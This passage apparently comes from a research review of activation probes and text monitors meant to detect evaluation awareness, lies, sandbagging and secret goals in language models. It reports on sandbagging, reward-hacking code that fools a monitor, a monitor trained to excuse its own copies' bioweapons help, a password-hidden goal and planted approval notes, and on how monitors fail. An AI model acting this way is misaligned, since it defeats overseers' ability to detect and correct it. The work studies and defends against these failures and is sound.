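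Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but its results fit a detector of source collections just as well as a detector of purpose. All the evaluation prompts come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and all the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT. The split was random, so the training set included examples from every collection in the test set. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could also have used length.

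The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, which contains little to show that someone is testing a model. A probe that classifies every such turn as an evaluation has probably learned to recognise text from MuTual.

Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and both probes classified all of them as deployment. She takes this as a warning against using the probes as general safety monitors. But it also means that the second probe missed every one of these free-form evaluation prompts, which came from collections it had not seen. A harmful request in a benchmark can look just like one from a real user, so even a genuine detector of evaluation prompts might miss many of them, but such a detector should have had the same difficulty with MuTual.

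Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, accept the repair as genuine, but their results with Devbunova's prompts add to the doubt. They asked open-weight models directly whether the prompts were evaluations. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers, or the second probe may succeed by recognising which collection each prompt came from.

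Devbunova's data would allow a stricter test. The developer could train the probe on all the ShareGPT messages but only some of the evaluation collections, say MMLU and ARC, then check whether it classifies GSM8K and MuTual as evaluations. A complete test would also need deployment messages from a source other than ShareGPT.

### Probes trained on matched wording

A developer can avoid the benchmark format during training by using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from questions such as whether the model is aware of being in an evaluation. They followed each question once with the answer for "yes" and once with the answer for "no", then used the average difference between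 the activations at the two answers as the probe.

On a dataset of test-like and deployment-like prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the probe detects meaningful features rather than spurious correlates. But each baseline covers only one simple property, and their own inspection suggests another possible correlate. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often contained more structured elements, and it mistook some users' mathematical requests for tests. The 0.816 is also the score of the best of 80 layers, which they chose using the same dataset.

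The same probe classified all the insider-trading prompts used to test deception monitors as evaluations, along with 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts. The model may recognize that the scenarios are tests, or the probe may be responding to the structure of the prompts. Devbunova's results make the second explanation more plausible, but they don't test it, because her standard probe had different training data.

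Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used more closely matched pairs. In each of 16 pairs, the task is the same, but one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two prompts of pair i and a(x) is the activation vector at the last token, the probe's direction is

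v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Topic, style and length are nearly the same within a pair, so they mostly cancel out. On six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe separated real users' messages from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers it scored below chance, especially in the Olmo models.

But the test data weren't matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the user messages and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. They think these features are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction, given how they built it. That is a fair point about the training, but a direction learned from the words "real user" and "AI evaluator" could still partly overlap with the difference between chatty and formal prompts, and that overlap would raise the probe's score on an unmatched test set.

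Within MASK alone, where the source collection is constant, Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with a language model's judgments of whether each response mentioned or hinted at a test. The rank correlation did not exceed 0.19 at any layer, and for four of the six models the best correlation was lower than the best from random directions. This doesn't refute the probe, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. But the main evidence that the probe detects anything is still the comparison between collections.

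The most informative combination is training on matched wording and testing on decorrelated data. Nayan and colleagues did this with ten Gemma models, using Nguyen and colleagues' method and Devbunova's four sets. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer and from 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Choosing the best layer on the test data probably inflates the first range. There may be a signal of evaluation that doesn't depend on format, but it is much weaker than the near-perfect results of Devbunova's second probe suggest.

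Rewriting prompts doesn't always separate the target from its correlates. In another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, a probe on Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 under rewrites that reduced the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the internal signal does not depend on format. But the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a notice that the assistant is undergoing testing, so any existing differences between the two kinds of prompt remained.

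### Default belief under role-play

Lie detectors face a similar problem when the system prompt reveals the label. Von Klinski and colleagues studied this with personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. A typical system prompt, "You are a staunch flat-earther," doesn't tell the model how to answer particular questions.

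A lie here is a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the model consistently states as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The default belief was established by sampling five answers to each question under the standard assistant prompt and discarding questions that the assistant got wrong. The final dataset has 1,486 questions. Each of three models answered every question twice, truthfully as the assistant and falsely as a persona, which gives 8,916 answers.

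Under this definition, a model lies when it plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat. Gupta and colleagues labelled very similar answers honest. Von Klinski and colleagues prefer the wider definition because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason.

In the original answers, the system prompt predicts the label perfectly. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answer after the persona prompt, so that both answers followed the same prompt, and called this the shared-persona prefill. With this change, the prompt no longer predicts the label. Truth also now conflicts with likelihood and compliance, because the true answer is out of character, which makes it less likely under the model's own probabilities, and it does not comply with the prompt.

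### Likelihood, private belief and compliance

Three further test sets each oppose the truth to one suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of them with wrong answers, it assigns a higher probability to the next wrong answer than to the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The false answer matches Nora's belief and the true one doesn't.
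- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is written as (13), and the false one as [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the label.

The three sets contain only 200, 200 and 400 answers, so they take little compute to run. Von Klinski and colleagues used them to test eight earlier probes, a version of one that they adapted for chat, and a new probe of their own. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An AUROC above 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more truthful than false ones.

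| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
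| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes' results on the original prompts do little to predict their results under the shared persona prompt. With the shared prompt, the instructed-pairs probe and the "did you lie?" probe both rank most pairs in the wrong order. Both were trained on data in which an instruction to be honest or deceptive predicts the label. The probe trained on DolusChat, which pairs true and false answers to the same prompt, performs almost the same in both settings.

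The training data don't fully explain a probe's score, however. An older probe by Zou and colleagues also learned from instructed pairs but fitted its direction differently. It scored 0.824 under the shared prompt on Llama and 0.201 on Gemma 3 27B. A developer can't assume that a result on one model holds for another, even if the probe is trained the same way.

The researchers had moved an answer to a prompt that didn't produce it, which might also explain the failures. To check this, they placed both answers after the standard assistant prompt, so that the false answer was the one moved. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the instructed-pairs probe 0.819, so moving an answer is not enough to cause the failures. The result also depends on whether likelihood and compliance favour the true answer, as they do under the assistant prompt, or the false one.

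### How the new probe was built

Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The model overwhelmingly favours the obedient answer, which is always labelled deceptive, so in these examples the true answer is both unlikely and disobedient. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the activations at the token that ends the answer.

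Further tests on Llama examined which changes mattered. The initial probe on factual statements read the last token of each statement and scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the token that ends the turn instead raised the score to 0.898. Under the same prompt, putting the statements into chat format made little difference, and adding the questions with conflicting instructions raised the score from 0.885 to 0.975. On the compliance test, those questions made nearly all the difference, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

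Von Klinski and colleagues recognise that the perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weak evidence on their own, because they designed the training data to remove these confounders. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contain no personas. The probe performs worse on fictional worlds. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3.

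The experiments also don't separate what the model believes from what is true. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the two always coincide in the persona data. The results can't show whether the probe would flag a model's honest mistake.

### A probe that passed all three tests

On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, although it had scored 1.000 with the original prompts and 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. A developer who suspected only those three confounders would have had good reason to trust the probe.

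Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain to be found. The probe's low score means that it ranks 83% of the pairs the wrong way round. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 0.5, so this one consistently tracks something that correlates with the false answers. This may be because the probe reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied, and after a persona prompt that answer may come from the persona. For example, a flat-earther persona that has just said the Earth is round would count that as a lie.

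The persona-belief test should have revealed such a problem, but Nora's belief is a single remark about arithmetic, which the model can easily ignore. A prompt that tells the model to be a flat-earther affects all of its output. Nobody has yet checked this explanation, but if it is right, the researchers identified the right confounder and tested too mild a form of it.

Failing a confounder test doesn't reliably predict failure elsewhere either. The DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score in the Llama table, 0.032, yet it did well under the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also breaks an instruction. The model's activations may represent following a rule about brackets quite differently from staying in character. The failed test does refute the claim that the probe detects lies regardless of compliance. Whether that disqualifies the monitor depends on how often telling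 the truth conflicts with following instructions in the setting where the monitor will run.

Removing a suspected confounder from the training data can also fail to fix the main problem. Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea that lie detectors fail because they learn from off-policy lies, which the model didn't choose to tell. They trained models to recognise lies that the same models had chosen to tell in 12 settings. The AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie seen in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

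### Sandbagging and the identity of the model

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as a model hiding a dangerous ability during a test. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it with classifiers on text embeddings. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging in an evaluation that mixed texts from different models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

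The classifiers had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. A developer can easily introduce this confounder by accident. If they train one model to underperform and collect honest answers from another, any difference in style between the two models predicts the label, even in randomly held-out texts.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by giving the classifiers only honest texts, from two different models. The classifiers still separated the two groups with high accuracy. Like the earlier comparison of two collections of harmless prompts, this check doesn't require the developer to guess what the confounder is. But a monitor that doesn't separate the two groups may still respond to confounders that don't differ between them.

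There was a second confounder in trusted monitoring, in which a model that the developers trust reads another model's outputs and rates how suspicious they are. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with whether the answer was correct, so wrong answers tended to be rated more suspicious. Since a sandbagging model gives wrong answers on purpose, such a monitor can seem to detect sandbagging while also flagging models that don't know the answer. A fair test needs honest wrong answers as well as deliberate ones.

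Researchers can apply the same idea to whole models. In an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some to underperform on evaluations (sandbagging) and others to serve as decoys. Both kinds could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. Another team tried to find the sandbagging models. A method that only detected unusual behaviour would have flagged the decoys too. The ten methods in the exercise had mixed success.

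*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't learn from labelled examples, so it can't pick up a shortcut from them. The method asks a model the same question in several wordings and measures how far apart the embeddings of its answers are. The premise is that a model without the relevant knowledge makes the same mistakes each time, whereas a model that pretends has to choose each time how to appear weak, and its choices won't match. Lin and colleagues report that it caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 13.

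Honest uncertainty is probably a confounder for this method. Hopkins and colleagues found that models sometimes change their answers at random, and a model that guesses may answer each wording differently without hiding anything. The most useful decorrelated test set for this method would therefore include questions on which honest models are known to guess.

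## Whether activations add anything to reading the text

A probe that passes every decorrelated test may still be redundant, because a language model reading the transcript might detect the same thing. A developer can partly predict when a probe will add to what that model detects.

### The information ceiling

Let O be everything a text monitor can observe, A the monitored model's activations and Y the label. If the model's weights don't change, the text determines the activations, so A = f(O) for a fixed function f. Sampling adds randomness, but the sampled words are part of the text, so this also holds for whole conversations.

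Gao calls the consequence the information ceiling. For an observer who has the text, the activations carry no further information about the label:

I(Y; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

The left side is the mutual information between Y and A given O, and H is the remaining uncertainty. The text determines the activations, so no uncertainty about them remains, whether or not an observer also knows the label. A monitor that applies a rule h to the activations decides h(A), which equals h(f(O)). A text monitor could compute h(f(O)) from the text, so the best possible text monitor does at least as well as the best possible probe.

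The proof assumes that O includes everything the activations depend on. If a text monitor sees a model's answer but not the system prompt, the activations may reveal something about the prompt that the answer doesn't. The proof also assumes a single fixed model. Suppose half the transcripts come from a model with a secret goal and half from a model without one, and both models write "I have no hidden goals". The text holds no information about which model wrote a given transcript, but the activations could hold up to 1 bit, which is enough to identify the model every time.

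A perfect text monitor is also very hard to build, because applying h(f(O)) means computing f, which amounts to running the monitored model. Real text monitors are usually different models with different knowledge, and many are smaller, so activations can still add usable information.

### Where to expect a gain

Before building a probe, a developer can ask whether the label depends on something a text monitor can't see or work out, such as a fact that the monitored model knows and the text monitor doesn't. Suppose a model answers 1,000 specialised chemistry questions, 500 correctly and 500 with deliberate errors. A text monitor that knows the chemistry behind 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest would label 60% of the answers correctly. A probe that detects a trace of the deliberate errors and labels 80% correctly would be a clear improvement. But the gain also depends on the text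 monitor, since a larger one that knows the chemistry behind 90% of the questions would label 95% of the answers correctly and outperform the probe.

Activations could plausibly also add information when the label concerns what a particular model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This behavior depends on the model's weights, and another model can only estimate it from the text and from how similar models behave.

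Activations can add much less when someone assigned the labels by reading the text. A request for bomb-making instructions is recognizably harmful from the text alone, so any monitor that reads as well as the labeller can reproduce the label. A probe may still save money or make different mistakes from the text monitor. The developer can check how the labels were assigned before collecting any activations.

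### Probes and language models on high-stakes requests

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a target of this last kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call an interaction high-stakes if its text indicates it might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled both the training and test examples. The researchers removed training examples that a word-count classifier could identify too easily, then trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and tasks with software tools.

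For comparison, they prompted or fine-tuned language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to do the same job. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of the language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the largest prompted models did better. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. However, the probe needed only about a millionth of the computation, assuming Llama was already running to answer the user.

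Combining an activation probe with a language model that reads the text often worked better than using either alone with the same amount of compute. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read only 40% of the cases, the combination did as well as that model did alone when it read all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, which did worse than the probe, improved the combination, so the two must have made different mistakes. Adding the probe did not make the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, more accurate.

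These results fit how the data was labelled. GPT-4o assigned the labels from the text alone, so a strong reader could in principle reproduce them, and the probe's main advantage was that it needed less compute. The probe sometimes relied on individual words. It classified a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

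Probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model when McKenzie and colleagues also trained them on labelled examples from the test settings. As few as 32 examples helped. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so the comparison favours the probes.

Another way to measure the gain is to show a text monitor the probe's scores. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared a language model that read only the transcript with one that also saw a deception probe's score for each token, and found a weak but encouraging improvement.

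### Predicting what a model will do

Gao tested monitors that used text, activations or both on four targets. On the high-stakes data, the text monitor used only words. For the other targets, it also used forecasts from Qwen-14B, a language model larger than either monitored model. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Target | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
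| Llama-3.2-3B will refuse the request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| A Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an instruction planted in its data | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| A Qwen2.5-7B agent will fail a task in a web browser | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Whether Llama refuses depends partly on how its developers trained it, and, as expected, its activations predict refusal better than the words and Qwen's forecasts together. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, adding activations raised the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72% and lowered the actual false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 2.4%.

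For the planted instructions, activations gave no reliable gain, even though this target also concerns what one model will do. On the training data, adding activations to the text slightly lowered the AUROC. For the browser tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from adding them ran from −0.010 to 0.057. If a target depends on the monitored model's weights, that is therefore a reason to try a probe, but not enough to predict that the probe will help. Conversely, the high-stakes result shows that a probe can improve on word counts even when a strong language model could read the target from the text. Gao therefore takes a gain over one text monitor as evidence of better prediction, not as evidence that activations contain information no reader could get from the text.

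### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer monitors use a second language model to describe activations in plain language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these descriptions reveal more than the input text. Earlier evaluations, for example, gave the tool activations from a model that had read a country's name, then asked the tool for that country's currency.

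Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the language model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this baseline answered 64% of questions correctly on average across six categories. The best activation-reading tool also scored 64%, and another scored 38%. For Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline scored 68% and the tools scored 61% and 27%. The researchers also reconstructed the input text from the activations. An ordinary model given this reconstruction answered most categories of question about as accurately as the best tool. A good score on this benchmark may therefore show only that the input text can be recovered from the activations.

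A fairer test needs knowledge that only the monitored model has. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, then asked the tools about these people. The tools got every question wrong. After the researchers trained the describing model on the same biographies, it could answer some questions, but it gave the same answers when given activations from a model that had never seen the biographies. It was evidently using its own knowledge, so a developer reading the descriptions would have learned nothing about the monitored model.

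In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with behaviour that arose without special training. An AI agent searched a model's responses to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

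Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. With the transcript alone, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 on 1,294 cases. When it also had one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812, depending on the tool. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of the tools, and its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

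The tools affected the predictions, but helped roughly as much as they hurt. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Opus noticed this without descriptions of the activations, but when given the descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. More generally, the descriptions often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where editing the prompt changed the behaviour.

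Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make such predictions about themselves and about each other. If a model had useful access to its own internal states, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, but neither model did. These results are strong evidence against a large general advantage for current tools. They don't set an upper limit on what activations could contribute, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt.

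### Questions on which two models disagree

An average over many cases can hide information that only one model has. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from just before the answer. For each model, they compared a probe on its own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same questions. All the probes learned from labels for that model's answers.

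On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so activations that predict a correct answer from Gemma also tend to predict one from Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

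In a comparison of four models on these questions, a model's own activations raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 over the best other model on two factual datasets, with a less consistent gain on a third. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. There was no advantage on mathematics. A developer might predict this, since models differ in which facts they remember, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem is largely visible in the problem itself.

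However, the selected questions put the other models' probes at a disadvantage, because they are exactly the ones on which another model's success is a misleading clue. The gain is therefore good evidence that some information is specific to each model. But a monitor in use would run on all the questions, and on those another model's activations usually worked just as well.

Much of the signal in a model's activations seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's activations for that list. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the advantage over guessing that probes trained on the full questions had.

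### Replaying the conversation

A monitor normally reads activations from the run in which the model produced its answer. It could instead read them from a replay, in which the same model reads the finished transcript. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor loses without access to the original run. They cite results from Li and colleagues and from Karvonen and colleagues as reasons to doubt that activations offer a consistent advantage.

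In their main task, a model reads a post by someone who asks whether they behaved badly, and answers A or B without writing out any reasoning. It does this once with a neutral question and once after the user has suggested an answer. Let q* be the suggested answer, q₀ the model's answer to the neutral question and q its answer after the suggestion. Oldfield and colleagues kept only cases with q = q* and defined the label as

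y = 1 if q₀ ≠ q*, and y = 0 if q₀ = q*

The monitor sees only the conversation with the suggestion and must tell whether the suggestion changed the answer.

Each monitor is a set of small trainable matrices that modify the monitored model's weights only after the conversation has ended. The modified model then answers the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" It can use the stored computations from every layer and token of the conversation, so a poor choice of layer can't explain a monitor's failure. To check that such a monitor can read activations, the researchers added either a random vector or its negative to the activations of Qwen3-14B. Monitors learned to tell which of the two had been added, although the text contained no clue.

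Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested separate monitors on the original computation and on three kinds of replay, always using labels from the original run:

- **Paraphrased.** GPT-5.4-nano rewords the post, and the model reads the new version with the original answer.
- **Serialised.** The words stay the same, but the whole conversation appears inside one user message, with tags that show who wrote what.
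- **Re-prompted.** The conversation keeps its words and format, but follows a system prompt that describes it as a replay.

The table shows mean AUROCs over five training runs.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
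| Serialised replay | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Re-prompted replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Before rounding, the original computation beat the best replay by 0.010, 0.014, 0.004 and 0.009. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for every model except Gemma 4 12B. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty somewhat, because the five runs reshuffled the same dataset and so shared many examples.

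In all three replays, the monitored model itself does the reading. The results show that most of the useful information reappears when it reads the same words again, so a developer who has kept transcripts but no activations can still train a good monitor. They don't show that an outside text monitor would do as well. The paraphrased replay did worst, probably because the effect of a suggestion can depend on the exact wording of the post, which the monitor in that replay never sees.

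The answer margin is a single number from the original run:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(suggested answer)

A value just below zero means the model only narrowly preferred the suggested answer, so the suggestion is more likely to have changed the answer. This simple score beat the monitors trained on paraphrased replays for all four models. A developer who compared a complex activation monitor only with those monitors would have overestimated what it adds beyond the model's output probabilities.

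The margin was less dependable in a second task. An AI agent retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. The retrieved data include a planted note saying that a human has already approved the change, and the monitor has to determine whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the margin scored 0.56 and the monitor trained on the original computation scored 0.94. For Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and that monitor scored 0.80, a difference that may be due to chance. The original computation beat the best replay by 0.011 and 0.009 in this task.

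The gain was often larger where behaviour was sensitive to wording. In 13 to 17% of the test cases in the first task, paraphrasing the post changed the model's answer to the neutral question, and therefore the label. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. Monitors trained on the original computation had the highest average for every model, and their lead was often comparatively large. Before training any monitor, a developer can count how often paraphrasing changes a model's behaviour. If it often does, there is more reason to store the original activations.

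Oldfield and colleagues also had monitors predict, before the model saw a suggestion, whether that suggestion would change the model's answer. In this experiment, which used only Qwen3-14B, monitors again predicted better from the original computation than from the replays. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on reading the computation while the model is following a suggestion.

### The case against relying on text

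FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, sees more promise in activations than these small gains suggest. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, its Deception Team (2026) argues that text monitoring has structural limits. A text monitor must be both trustworthy and strong enough to understand the model it watches, and a developer may have no model that is both. A deceptive model might also leave no evidence in its text.

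The team trained three models to illustrate these problems. The first is an accurate safety monitor, except that it always declares a transcript safe if it shows a copy of itself helping with biological weapons. It recognises its own transcripts without a label. The second writes programs that pass a known test by storing the expected result, then justifies this with a dubious argument that persuaded a small monitor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even after the team had warned it about this trick. The third always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and denies having any such goal unless the user gives a password.

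The first two examples are failures of particular monitors, because the help with weapons and the stored test result are both in the text, where a stronger or more honest monitor could find them. The third is closer to a real limit, because a denial by itself reveals nothing. A reader with enough physics answers could still notice the repeated word, but a secret goal that has not yet affected the model's behaviour would leave no such trace. The team gives no probe results for any of the three models, so the examples show that text monitors have weaknesses but not that activations would overcome them.

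FAR.AI's team expects activations to help because strategic deception probably requires a model to track both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving. Angelou and Smith's doubts that deception has a simple internal sign apply to this argument. The team acknowledges that a probe can miss information or pick out the wrong signal, and that a language model's broad knowledge may help it handle unfamiliar situations better. It also says that work remains to show that activation monitors do at least as well as text monitors in typical cases.

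Stronger evidence for reading activations comes from exercises in which investigators look for a secret that researchers have trained into a model. In one that Anthropic ran, the team without access to the model's internals failed to find the hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools for reading activations have clearly helped in such exercises, and suggest why the same kinds of tool didn't help in their own test. A model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word as it begins to reply, even though the word appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts that the text doesn't explain. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, which a text monitor can also read.

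The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Activations can add the most when the missing information is in the model's weights instead of the transcript. But secrets from narrow training may be unusually easy to find, and results in these exercises can vary considerably with the training method. So a developer who wants a probe for secret goals should test it on models given secrets by several training methods, and compare it with a text monitor that reads the same transcripts.

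## Which early measurements foretold performance on new data

A developer can compare a probe with a text monitor only on existing labelled data. To predict whether the probe will work on conversations from elsewhere, the developer needs an early measurement with a record of predicting such results.

A study tests a forecast if the researchers commit to a prediction without using labels from the new data, then check it on data from a different source than the training data. Of the ten studies from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to this standard, four meet it. Two of their four predictions held up in part, and the other two mostly failed. The other six studies found links between early measurements and performance only after the results were in, never tested their measurement on data from another source, or only documented failures.

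### The choice of instruction pair

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines which choices matter most in building an instructed-pairs probe. For the study, a language model wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts. Sixteen pairs target particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment. Seven are controls about other behaviour, such as joking, and the remaining 34 reword the general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

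The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts in the training statements, the layer and the tokens the probe read. They measured each probe's AUROC on 150 examples from three deception datasets, then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in score among the four choices. The share that belongs to the prompt pair is

share = Σ (mₚ − m)² / Σ (s − m)²

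where s is a probe's score, m is the average of all scores, mₚ is the average for probes with the same prompt pair, and both sums run over all the probes. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompt pair's share was 71.0%.

These shares depend on which options the researchers compared. Suppose one prompt pair scores 0.9 and 0.8 at two layers, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The choice of prompt pair then explains 90% of the variance in scores. If the second pair were nearly identical to the first and scored 0.88 and 0.78, the choice would explain only 4%. The researchers wrote prompts on very different themes but tried only three layers, which may account for part of the gap between the shares.

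A developer can use this result to decide where to spend effort, but not to predict which prompt will work. The paper also presents it as evidence that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But a probe that detected traces of the instruction's wording would also depend heavily on the prompt and very little on the facts, so the result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

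One common early measurement is how well a probe separates honest from deceptive answers on held-out examples from its own training dataset. This was almost useless for predicting how well a probe trained on other data would do on that dataset. Separate probes trained on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested on the remaining 20% had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard instructed-pairs probe, which was not trained on any of these datasets, scored from 0.374 to 0.984 on them.

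### Matching the probe to the type of deception

The standard probe averaged 0.689 across the ten datasets. Choosing the single probe that did best on the 150 validation examples raised the average modestly, to 0.721, but three of the ten datasets had supplied those examples.

Choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose each one after seeing how all the deception-specific probes scored on that dataset. The lay summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the gain as a 20% improvement in detection accuracy. A developer without labels for the new data couldn't choose probes this way, and the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

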